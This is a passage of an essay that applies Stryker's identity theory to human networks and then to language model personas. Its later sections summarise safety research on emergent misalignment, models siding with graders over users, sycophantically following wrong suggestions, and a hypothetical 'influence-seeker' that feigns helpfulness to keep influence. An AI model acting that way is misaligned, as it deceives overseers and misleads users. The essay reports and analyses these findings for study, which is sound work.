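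A salient identity can also create embeddedness. Someone who talks about church everywhere is more likely to invite Grace to dinner with her sister, whereas someone who prefers to keep religion private may make sure the two never meet. Martin might have kept his church friends apart from his family for this reason. Embeddedness would then predict salience even without affecting it.

People's habits in answering rating scales can't easily explain this finding. A respondent who favours high numbers will report closer friends and a greater likelihood of mentioning an identity, but this habit has little to do with whether the people in their network have met each other. If such habits explained the results, the strength of ties should have predicted salience better than embeddedness did.

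The null results for proportion and strength are less secure than the positive result for embeddedness. An effect as small as the one in the panel of science students is easy to miss, and the null results are strong evidence against a large effect only if their margins of error are narrow. The three measures may also overlap, since close friends are more likely than acquaintances to meet a person's family. If closeness leads to such meetings, and the meetings make the identity salient, controlling for embeddedness will hide the effect of closeness.

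People's identities also have sources outside their networks. *Interpersonal networks and social categories* (2003) proposes a model in which social categories and interpersonal networks are independent settings for identity. Religion can involve both. A Muslim in a mostly Christian town may often have to explain her faith to strangers, whether or not she knows anyone at the mosque, so her religious identity could be highly salient for reasons that a map of her relationships would not show.

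### A share is not a count

Stryker's defenders could reply that Walker and Lynn did not measure interactional commitment as the theory defines it. Stets and Serpe define it by the number of people and interactions that go with an identity. By that definition, someone with ten church friends in a network of fifty has more interactional commitment than someone with three in a network of five. Ranking the two by proportion reverses the order, since church friends make up 20 percent of the first network and 60 percent of the second.

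Some studies that counted ties did find an effect, including Callero's study of blood donors. *Organizational identification*, which uses a survey at an academic institution, found that the size of people's networks helped explain how strongly they identified with the organisation, and that the effect of strong relationships depended on prestige. This is only indirect support for Stryker, because identifying with an organisation is closer to prominence than to salience.

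The reply is fair, but a proportion is still informative because it reflects a lack of outside ties, which helped keep Kornhauser's radicals in their parties. If commitment strongly affected salience, it would be surprising to find no relationship between the proportion and salience.

The measure of embeddedness could also depend on the number of ties. This is an inference from Walker and Lynn's description of the measure, and it applies only if breadth means the share of other people whom at least one role-based other knows. Suppose each church friend has a 20 percent chance of knowing any given person in the rest of the network. On average, two church friends will then know about 36 percent of those people between them, while ten will know about 89 percent. People with more church friends would score higher on embeddedness even if each friend were no better connected, so the result could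 partly reflect interactional commitment. Counting links as a share of all possible links would avoid this problem, because the expected score would be 20 percent in both cases.

### Closeness and the pain of loss

The exit-cost formula suggests a different explanation for the null result on the strength of ties, though Stryker and Serpe do not offer it. Close friendships often survive when one friend gives up an identity, so the closeness of a relationship differs from how much of it a person would lose. Suppose Martin rates a church friend at 9 and would lose a fifth of that relationship if he left the church. The loss is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. If he rates an acquaintance at 3 and would lose nine-tenths of that relationship, the loss is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7. The acquaintance therefore adds more to the exit cost, even though a measure of closeness would rank the friend higher.

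This may explain part of the null result, but probably not all of it. Morris's and Lee's positive results also concern how people felt about their relationships rather than whether those relationships would end. If closeness is too poor a measure for the null result to be evidence against Stryker's theory, the theory's defenders should also be cautious about using Morris's and Lee's results to support it.

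### Embeddedness as an exit cost

Defenders could go further and argue that embeddedness measures how much a person would lose by leaving better than the proportion or strength of ties does. This reply is also an inference from the formula. If Helen left the church, she might lose more than her church friendships. Her husband would have to choose between Sunday lunch at Grace's house and Sunday lunch with her, and she would see less of the neighbour she usually meets there. Martin could leave without his wife or neighbour noticing much difference.

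Suppose that by leaving, Martin and Helen would each lose half of every relationship with a church friend. Each has four such friends at a weight of 7, so each would lose 14 points. Suppose Helen also rates her husband at 10, her sister at 8, her neighbour at 4 and her colleague at 3, and would lose a fifth of each of those relationships. That adds 5 points, so her exit cost is 19 and Martin's is still 14. On this reading, Walker and Lynn's result supports Stryker's central idea, although it suggests that researchers have been counting too few of the relationships that leaving would affect.

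But embeddedness can also reduce what a person loses by leaving. Helen would still meet Grace through her husband and neighbour, while Martin has no reason to see Grace except at church. If this means that Helen would lose only three-tenths of each church friendship, those losses fall to 8.4 points and her total to 13.4, slightly less than Martin's. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger, so defenders can't assume that people lose more by giving up a more embedded identity.

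Whether leaving a group endangers a member's relationships there probably depends on how the group treats people who leave. Members of Kornhauser's radical parties treated leavers as renegades, so a man whose wife belonged to the party put his marriage at risk if he left. In a relaxed parish, a husband who leaves may keep his friends there because his wife stays. If embeddedness makes an identity salient by giving members more to lose by leaving, its effect should be stronger in groups that shun former members. If it works through practice, it should matter in both kinds of group. Researchers could measure dependence directly by asking respondents about each person they named, "Would you still see them if you stopped going to church?"

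### Overlap in southern California

A person's networks can also overlap because the same people belong to more than one. If Helen's husband sang in the church choir, he would belong to both her family and her church network. This kind of overlap is slightly different from embeddedness, which can be high even if her church friends belong only to her church network, as long as they know the rest of her network.

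Stryker, Serpe and Hunt (2005), in *Making Good on a Promise*, examined what makes people committed to relationships in the family, at work and in voluntary associations. They used survey data from the five Californian counties that Owens and Serpe also studied. They considered three levels of social structure. Large-scale structures include ethnicity, education and gender. Intermediate structures include neighbourhoods and schools, which affect whom people meet. Proximate structures, such as families and sports teams, are closest to people's relationships.

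Unlike the large-scale characteristics, overlap between people's role networks had a strong effect on commitment. Serpe and Stryker suggest that this may be because overlap builds trust, which is plausible, since people who work together and also run a scout troop together have more chances to learn whether they can rely on each other. But overlap could also raise commitment scores without increasing trust. If a man works with his wife, time with her can count towards his commitment to both work and family, and he can truthfully say he would miss her in both roles.

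The Californian result fits a longer version of Stryker's chain, in which overlap increases commitment and commitment then increases salience. But the outcome in this study was commitment, so it provides no evidence about the last step. The longer chain also doesn't fit easily with Walker and Lynn's result. If overlap affected salience only through commitment, it should predict salience less well than commitment does, but Walker and Lynn found that embeddedness predicted salience and the measures closest to commitment did not.

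Either embeddedness affects salience by some other route, such as practice, or the proportion and strength of ties are poor measures of commitment. Both may be partly right. A study that measured overlap, embeddedness, the number of ties and the likely loss of each tie in the same people could distinguish between them. Comparing several identities within each person would be especially useful. In a small village where everybody knows everybody, all of a person's identities may be highly embedded, so embeddedness would do little to explain why one is more salient than another.

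### Networks made of identities

Later work on embeddedness and identity networks has paid more attention to well-being. Walker returned to the subject in *The Contingent Value of Embeddedness* (2015), which relates the density of people's networks to their well-being and so is not a replication of the finding about salience.

In *Identity Networks as a New Frontier*, Ramos and Restrepo Ochoa mapped networks of a person's identities rather than of the people they know. They asked about 350 American adults whether having one identity made another easier or harder. For example, being a friend might make it easier to be a mother, while being an employee might make it harder. Well-being was associated with how common interference between people's identities was, how intense it was, and how often one identity helped another.

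These results don't test Stryker's argument, because the outcome was well-being and the links were between identities. They suggest another reason embeddedness might matter. If Grace looks after Helen's children while Helen is at work, being a churchgoer makes it easier for Helen to be a mother and an employee. Helen then has practical reasons to think about church on a weekday, and if she left, she would lose a babysitter as well as a friend. Researchers would have to map the same people's social networks and the links between their identities to find out whether identities that help other identities are also more salient.

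## What would count as commitment in a language model's training

If a language model scored lower on half its training tasks whenever it wasn't acting as the helpful assistant, those lower scores would be something like the relationships a person loses by giving up an identity.

Nobody appears to have applied Stryker's concept of commitment to language models, although several writers have borrowed related ideas. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) draws on self-categorization theory, which concerns the groups people see themselves as part of, and on trait activation theory, which holds that cues in a situation bring out particular traits. Both theories help explain when an identity becomes active, but neither refers to the relationships someone would lose by giving it up. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats identity as a collective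 choice, because other people's behaviour and expectations limit who a person can be.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the most similar vocabulary, but its "commitments" are active goals, policies and plans. An agent could have many such commitments even if nothing in its training depended on a persona. The paper's "identity hierarchy" consists of layers of description, from memory slots up to statements such as "I am FinanceBot", and doesn't rank identities by how readily an agent invokes them.

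### What a candidate has to satisfy

The counterpart of salience is a persona's prevalence, meaning how often the model produces it across situations. A feature of training that explains prevalence has to exist before researchers measure prevalence. Otherwise prevalence may have produced the feature, just as the runner may join a club because she already thinks of herself as a runner. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the procedure scores, so a persona that already appears often gets more of its answers scored. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by fixing the tasks and scoring rules in advance and then measuring prevalence in copies of the model saved during training.

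Researchers also need a measurement from the start of whichever stage they are studying. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports internal patterns for persona traits within the first 0.22 percent of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. A researcher who measures only at the end of reinforcement learning could easily credit that stage with a persona that formed long before it.

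The feature must also be measurable separately from prevalence. Counting how many training answers are in the assistant's voice, and then how many test answers are, comes close to measuring the same thing twice. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* more usefully distinguishes the influence of a "cognitive pattern", a computation that affects what a model does, from what gets the pattern selected. It defines influence by how much the pattern changes the model's actions and across how many contexts, which is close to salience. Patterns are selected through the consequences their behaviour has in training, and a counterpart of commitment has to be found among those consequences.

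Finally, the model has to lose something if it drops the persona. A model might learn to play a pirate from reading a thousand pirate stories, but score just as well on every task without ever sounding like one.

### Training situations in the exit-cost formula

The formula for Ruth's exit cost can be reused with training situations in place of relationships:

exit cost = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

For each kind of situation, s is now the share of its success that the model would lose if it could no longer produce the persona, and w is the weight that training gives that kind of situation.

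In pretraining, success means low prediction error. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these are consistent, working them out makes the speaker's text easier to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model that can't represent David's ambition will have trouble predicting that he writes a lukewarm reference. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 when it represents David's character and 1/4 when it doesn't. Losing the persona then raises the prediction error on that word from 1 bit to 2.

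In reinforcement learning, the loss from dropping a persona is a lower score. If a model's explanations of fractions average 0.9 when it answers as a patient tutor and 0.54 when it doesn't, the share lost is 0.4. To estimate this share, researchers could suppress the persona and score the model again. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a model's network that control character traits, and researchers could suppress those patterns. They would have to check that doing so removed the tutor's patience but not the model's grasp of fractions.

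An exact equation links lost reward to prevalence. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, score how strongly each answer displays a trait and calculate how much more or less likely a training update makes that answer. They show that the change in the trait's average level equals the covariance between these two quantities, provided that a given answer keeps the same trait score. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

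For a persona that is either present or absent in an answer, the equation for a single situation reduces to:

change in prevalence = p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the persona's current prevalence. An update multiplies the probability of answers with the persona by r₁ on average, and of answers without it by r₀. If the persona appears in 20 percent of answers, r₁ is 1.1 and r₀ is 0.975, prevalence rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.02, to 22 percent. If the model never produces a persona, p is zero and the update can't make that persona more common, however well it would have scored.

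How much worse answers score without the persona helps determine the gap between r₁ and r₀, because training makes low-scoring answers less likely. But the equation holds for any update, so it can't show that the persona caused the higher scores. It also doesn't predict whether success as a tutor in fractions lessons makes the tutor persona appear when a user asks for help with a holiday, a step that is also weak in the argument about people.

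### Number, weight and shared machinery

The counterpart of interactional commitment is the number of distinct situations in which success depends on the persona. A thousand fractions questions with different numbers are closer to one situation than to a thousand, so researchers would have to decide in advance how to group questions into situations, much as they have to choose between counting Ruth's colleagues and counting the hours she spends with them.

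Some theory suggests that variety in training matters. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training favours reasoning about how to get reward over narrower behaviours that happen to earn it. Diverse training might also favour a helpful persona that works everywhere. But the toy model suggests that it could instead favour a habit of working out what the scorer rewards, which would also succeed in many situations and could accompany almost any persona.

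The weight that training gives each situation is a stand-in for affective commitment. Developers can raise it by showing a situation more often or by making its scores change the model more. The weight has to reflect how strongly a better answer in that situation shifts the model, because the nominal size of the reward is a poor guide. For example, Soubki and colleagues use a method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question, so adding ten points to every one of those scores has no effect.

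Training on an example once at ten times the weight has roughly the same effect as training on it ten times, as long as each update is small. The formula's assumption that many light ties add up to one heavy one is therefore more reasonable for a model than it was for Ruth. But this equivalence also means that researchers couldn't distinguish the two kinds of commitment by counting training examples, and would have to count different situations instead.

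Embeddedness would be how much the persona shares internal mechanisms with the model's other abilities. Researchers could estimate it by suppressing the persona and measuring how much worse the model became at tasks such as translation or arithmetic. Some sharing is likely, because Marks and colleagues describe models using the same internal representations for the assistant as for human and fictional characters.

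As with Helen's church friends, it is unclear whether embeddedness increases or reduces what is lost on exit. If the tutor's habit of checking each step also keeps the model's arithmetic accurate, removing the tutor would damage the arithmetic. But if a dozen other characters use the same machinery, one of them could take over the tutor's work with little loss. Embeddedness also fits the first condition poorly, because shared machinery develops during training and a persona that already appears widely has had more opportunity to acquire it. Researchers would therefore have to measure embeddedness in an early copy of the model and prevalence in a later one.

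### A tutor and a butler

Suppose a developer trains a model on equal amounts of text about two characters, a patient tutor and a sarcastic butler, until it can play both equally well. In reinforcement learning, each character then gets 1,000 practice conversations, 250 in each of four situations. The model tries every situation with and without the character equally often. Each character's four weights add up to 4, so neither gets more training overall.

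| Persona | Situation | Share of score lost without the persona | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Teaching fractions | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tutor | Debugging code | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tutor | Commenting on essays | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tutor | Explaining recipes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Tutor, total** | | **1.4** | **4** | **1.4** |
| Butler | Writing comic dialogue | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
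| Butler | Answering trivia | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Butler | Drafting emails | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Butler | Summarising films | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Butler, total** | | **0.8** | **4** | **2.0** |

The tutor scores higher than the butler on the interactional measure, 1.4 to 0.8, because it helps in four situations and the butler helps in only one. When the weights are included, the butler leads 2.0 to 1.4, because the developer cares a great deal about comedy. An account based only on the amount of text would predict a tie.

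The developer could then give the model requests unlike any of the eight situations, such as planning a holiday, without mentioning either character. If the tutor appeared more often, that would suggest that the number of situations mattered more than their weight. But the tutor might also appear more often because patience suits holiday planning better than sarcasm does. To address this, the developer could train a second model with the characters swapped, so that sarcasm helped in four situations and patience in one. Averaging the two models' results would cancel most of either character's initial advantage.

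This example uses scores because prediction alone makes it hard to separate how much text a persona has from how much the model would lose by dropping it. A model predicting a transcript of the butler answering trivia would need the persona to get his sarcasm right, even though the facts would be the same without him. In pretraining, losing any persona with a distinctive voice would therefore make the model's predictions worse, and the loss is usually greater when there is more text in that voice.

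### Cases that look like commitment

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. If the developer asks for a pirate, the model will probably sound like one throughout, but the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the persona may vanish when the prompt is removed. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the persona a model expresses from the prompt that elicits it, and points out that expression can be low by default and high on request. Researchers should therefore measure prevalence in Stryker's sense without such a request, just as they wouldn't measure the salience of a man's religion by telling him to talk about it.

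How easily a prompt works may still reveal something about training. In exploratory tests, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that two models were easier to convince that they were Claude, Anthropic's assistant, than that they were other assistants. One proposed explanation is that the models already favoured Claude. That would explain why one identity takes hold more easily than another, but it would not show whether success in training ever depended on being Claude.

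Repeating a name is different because it can change the weights. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. But a model can predict that statement in English and in any voice, so training doesn't penalize it for never playing Pangolin. Repetition can therefore produce persona behaviour without commitment, somewhat as the solitary poet's devotion may produce salience without ties to readers.

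Role-play also doesn't count as commitment if success doesn't depend on it, as when a model answers trivia as a butler. Requests for bad behaviour are harder to classify. Marks and colleagues compare rewarding a model for meeting them to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. If a user asks for insecure code and the model gets a high score for writing it, the score depends on the code being insecure, but the persona it depends on is an obliging assistant, not a malicious programmer. A researcher who labelled personas by the content of the answers would wrongly conclude that leaving the malicious programmer persona would lower the score.

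The most misleading case is a trait that accompanies success without causing it, which Soubki and colleagues call a hitchhiker. Suppose a model's careful answers to arithmetic questions tend to be formal and its careless ones chatty, and the scorer checks only the arithmetic. Training will make formal answers more common, even though the model would score just as well if it gave the same correct answers in a chatty voice. Those scores are like the chemistry student's ties to her flatmates, which she would keep if she switched to history.

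Because a trait can spread by hitchhiking, its rising prevalence is not evidence of an exit cost. A researcher could test for hitchhiking by having the model give correct answers equally often in both voices. If formality then stopped spreading, it had been a hitchhiker. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. A claim about commitment would need that sort of measurement as well as a count of how often a persona appears.

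### GPT-4o and its users

Some people do have lasting ties to a model's persona. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users, users of the older model protested within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced that GPT-4o would return and remarked on how attached some people were to specific models, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported.

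Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the protest's hashtag. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and about 6 percent expressed both. Losing a model one depends on for work is more like Ruth losing her salary than losing her ties to her colleagues.

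These figures don't show how many people were attached. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are likely to feel more strongly than those who don't. The figures also depend on how attachment is defined. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found it in 38 percent of English posts and 78 percent of Japanese posts from the first 48 hours. In a much larger collection, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) assigned about 15 percent of the posts it could classify to experiences with GPT-4o, a broader theme than attachment.

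The protest that followed GPT-4o's removal can't count as commitment for GPT-4o. In Stryker's theory, the person who holds the identity is the one who loses the relationships, but here the users lost them. The removal didn't change GPT-4o's weights, and its training could not have depended on a protest that came later.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o could count as commitment for the models that followed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The attachment existed before those models did, researchers could measure it separately from how the new models behaved, and users would lose something if the warmth disappeared. *The behavioral selection model* allows for this kind of influence by treating developers as a second source of selection, since they test models, decide which to release and change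 how the next ones are trained.

OpenAI's announcement lists improvements to personality and new controls for warmth, but it doesn't specify how user feedback entered training. If users' ratings became part of the reward, users' ties to the model would affect the exit cost directly. If OpenAI only added a menu of styles, the effect would be closer to that of a system prompt. In both cases, people at OpenAI made the decision and could weigh the users' loss against their other concerns.

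OpenAI evidently did weigh users' attachment to GPT-4o against other things, because it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated might be 100,000 people. The strength of these users' ties may help explain why the model was saved in August, and their small number may help explain why it was retired in February. OpenAI also believed that newer models now offered much of what these users wanted, which would mean they lost less of each tie.

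Stronger attachment from users can even make a persona less prevalent, because a developer who considers such attachment unhealthy may train the next model to avoid it. Fortune reported that the newer models had extra guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships that some users had formed with GPT-4o. Stryker's argument has no equivalent, since children's strong attachment to their father doesn't ordinarily lead anyone to weaken his identity as a father.

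It is also uncertain what the users were tied to. Lai recounts earlier research finding that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service and others mourned it as dead. The mourners' tie depended on the particular product. Any users who succeeded in recreating their companion would have kept part of the relationship through a different model, so their tie depended on the persona.

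### Where people and models differ

A model ordinarily has no lasting partners in training. It may answer ten thousand questions about fractions, but no pupil remembers the last lesson or is hurt if the tutor doesn't come back. The formula still applies, because it requires only situations that recur and go worse without the persona. But such training lacks the part other people play in holding someone to an identity. Unlike the comrades of Kornhauser's radicals, a training task doesn't respond when the model drops a persona in another task.

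A reward weight of 2.5 on comic dialogue gives comedy a larger effect on the training update, but it doesn't imply that the model has any feeling for comedy. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar reservation about "motivations", its term for internal features that help produce personas, and doesn't claim that models feel desires. Assistants express frustration and joy, and may represent emotions internally, but the developer's training setup fixes the weight whether they do or not. The weight therefore corresponds to affective commitment only in its place in the formula, and a result about weights couldn't show that love or grief makes an identity salient in people.

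Another objection is that a person adjusts to the threat of loss, while a training procedure adjusts a model. This difference matters less than it first seems, because people's commitments also depend on surroundings they only partly choose, such as those Stryker and colleagues studied, and people can practice a role without thinking about what they might lose. Training can work in a similar way. Worry and planning have no obvious counterpart in a model unless it reasons about its own training. *The behavioral selection model* describes a hypothetical "influence-seeker" that chooses actions to preserve its influence. Such a model might keep acting as the helpful assistant for as long as that preserved its influence, like the churchgoer who has lost his faith.

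The difference in timing is harder to answer. A father's relationships depend on his being a father every day, but scores affect a model only during training. If a finished model drops the tutor persona in the middle of a conversation, its weights don't change and no later score falls. Its situation is closer to that of Maria, the former Swedish officer, than to that of someone still in the army. Stryker's theory predicts that an identity will fade once it loses its ties, but a model's persona can't fade in this way while its weights are fixed. To test this prediction, a researcher would have to resume training on tasks that no longer rewarded the tutor.

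## What training experiments show about language model personas

Researchers have varied how much training a model gets, what it trains on and which answers score well, and measured how it behaves. They did this to make models safer or to understand training, not to test identity theory. Most measured how a model's assistant persona behaves, but the counterpart of salience is how often a persona appears. For example, a man can become a stricter father without his identity as a father becoming more salient.

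The number of situations in training is also hard to separate from the amount of training. A developer who adds ten new kinds of task to a training run usually adds more training too, much as someone who joins three clubs meets more people and also spends more time with people.

### More kinds of task

Variety in training conversations could matter even if the amount of training stays the same. If a model practices on 1,000 conversations about fractions, a trick that works only for fractions gets as much practice as a habit that works in every subject, such as checking each step. If the developer spreads the 1,000 conversations evenly over ten subjects, each subject's own trick gets only 100 rounds of practice, while the general habit still gets 1,000.

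Apollo Research's framework leads to the same prediction: with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The prediction is about strategies such as seeking reward, not identities. *Physics of RL* labels the idea a hypothesis. In its toy model, a habit that starts out rarer needs more varied training to prevail, and each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. A patient tutor persona that helped in every subject might benefit similarly.

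*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes the largest relevant experiment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads beyond the tasks that reward it, which is a question about safety rather than identity theory. They wrote conversations covering 12 domains, including health, law and education, and rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning, and standard tasks made up the rest. A comparison model got the same amount of training on standard tasks alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception and cheating, and its average advantage was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense.

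The researchers then limited the 5 percent to conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average advantage of 11.3 points. For example, it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.136. Rewarding good behaviour in one domain evidently improved it in others.

These results aren't evidence that variety doesn't matter. The averages of 9.1 and 11.3 come from different sets of tests, so comparing them can't show whether 12 domains worked better than one. More importantly, both models presumably also answered as the helpful assistant in the other 95 percent of training. Suppose Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, takes a course on being honest with patients and also becomes more honest with her children. The course has changed how she behaves in her roles, but not how many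 relationships depend on them. Similarly, the health conversations changed the behaviour of a persona that the model was already using in many other situations.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. The study was about how fine-tuning generalises and was not designed to test a theory of identity, but two of its findings are relevant.

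First, the model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. So the outcome depended partly on what the model was like beforehand, as it did for the boy who arrived at science camp already convinced he was an engineer. Second, the narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping ways on the training and test questions. This suggests that training on a few situations can change mechanisms that the model also uses in many others. If personas spread like this, embeddedness might predict their prevalence better than the number of situations does, as Walker and Lynn found for people's identities.

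### More training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers the best evidence that quantity alone matters, though it studies why safety training wears off and also does not address identity theory. A model that predicts a body of text well can also compress it well, so compression measures how closely the model still fits each set of text it has learned from. When the researchers disturbed a model's training, its fit to each set changed in inverse proportion to the set's size. If this rule held exactly, a model that had learned from a million pages of general text and a thousand pages of conversation would lose a thousand times as much of its fit to the conversations as to the general text. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

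On this account, the helpful assistant persona should be fairly easy to dislodge, because a model learns much of it late and from relatively little text. But pretraining text is also far more varied than fine-tuning conversations, so its effects may last because of its quantity, its variety, or both.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a large increase in quantity can make little difference. The researchers tested whether a model behaves the way its training text describes AI systems behaving, though they did not frame this as a test of identity theory. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most mentions of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations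 for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The artificial documents covered situations similar to some of these scenarios but not others. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
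|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. Much of the effect remained after fine-tuning. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

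Another model was trained on documents about well-behaved AI only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, so it got roughly a tenth as many as the model trained on them throughout. After fine-tuning, and apparently without the system prompt, it made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference could be chance. Ten times as much text therefore made little or no difference, although the timing also changed, and late text may have more influence because less training follows it.

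The effect of documents about badly behaved AI is even harder to explain by quantity. The model that saw these documents throughout pretraining behaved better after fine-tuning than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

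The researchers assigned the AI assistant persona in the prompt, so these figures show what the models had learned about being an AI assistant but not how often they would act as one. The experiment changed the meanings attached to an identity, which is closer to what Burke and Reitzes studied than to salience in Stryker's sense.

Evidence conflicts on whether more reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to side with its grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of the model o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later copies sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both experiments were designed to detect reward-seeking, not to test how identities become salient.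 Even in o3, the later copies had probably trained on more distinct problems as well as for longer, so the finding doesn't show whether the variety or the quantity of training mattered.

### What earns the score

The exit-cost formula requires a model's success to depend on the persona, so reading about a persona or practising it shouldn't be enough. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that comes close to testing this part of Stryker's argument, although they used it to rule out another explanation for their safety results. They trained a third model on the same conversations across many domains, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. This model was not significantly better than the comparison model on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits was significantly better on seven.

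The conversations alone therefore had little effect, and the reward caused most of the change. This fits the idea that dependence matters more than exposure. But the result is evidence about traits such as honesty rather than personas, because the helpful assistant could have earned high scores under either reward. A closer test would reward one persona and not another for answers of equal quality.

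Soubki and colleagues varied how often a behaviour earned reward, though they were studying hitchhiking traits, not testing identity theory. They trained a small model, with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the suggestion. Every run had 100 updates and 1,600 questions, and the researchers repeated each condition three times.

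Models whose suggestions had been correct at least half the time during training followed almost every wrong suggestion when tested. All the training runs were equally long, so the amount of training can't explain this.

In the exit-cost formula, the share of success that a model would lose by ignoring the suggestions depends on how accurate they are. With four possible answers, a model that could only guess would be correct 25 percent of the time. It would lose half of its success by ignoring suggestions that were correct 50 percent of the time, and about 72 percent by ignoring suggestions that were correct 90 percent of the time. The losses would be smaller if the model could do some of the arithmetic.

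This is good evidence that dependence shapes behaviour in situations like those in training. It is weaker evidence for anything like salience, because the test, like the training, consisted of arithmetic questions with suggested answers. Researchers could check whether the same models had become more likely to agree with users about films or politics.

### Personas under pressure

A person with a salient identity should keep acting on it even when the situation gives them some reason not to. The nearest equivalent for a model is a persona that persists despite attempts to replace it through prompting or more training. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried both, again to study safety rather than identity.

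For the first test, the researchers began conversations with a prompt that asked for a bad medical adviser, who would be overconfident and leave out important considerations. The model that had received only standard training fell from an average score of 0.395 to 0.144 on five health and mental health tests. The model rewarded for good traits fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about 0.09 when asked for a careful medical adviser, so the second model hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts.

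This pattern is useful because an identity that nobody could set aside would be a compulsion. A man whose identity as a father is highly salient can still behave as an employee at work. But the scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether the assistant persona was present, so the trained model might have adopted the bad adviser's manner and still given safer advice.

For the second test, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 on a broad test of misalignment and 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment. The model rewarded for good traits lost only 0.08 and 0.07. It was less resistant on two health tests, where it lost 0.31 and 0.21, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for the model without reinforcement learning.

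The researchers acknowledge that the comparison model is a serious weakness in this test because it had received no reinforcement learning. Any long period of such training might have produced the same resistance, so the result can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from the effect of more training.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main parts of the study with open models, though they weren't studying identity. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 updates, each using 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The model improved in domains the training hadn't covered and became more resistant to prompts asking for harmful personas. They got much weaker results with two other models. They suspect that their artificial conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room for improvement. Either explanation would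 make it risky to generalise from a single model about how durable a persona is.

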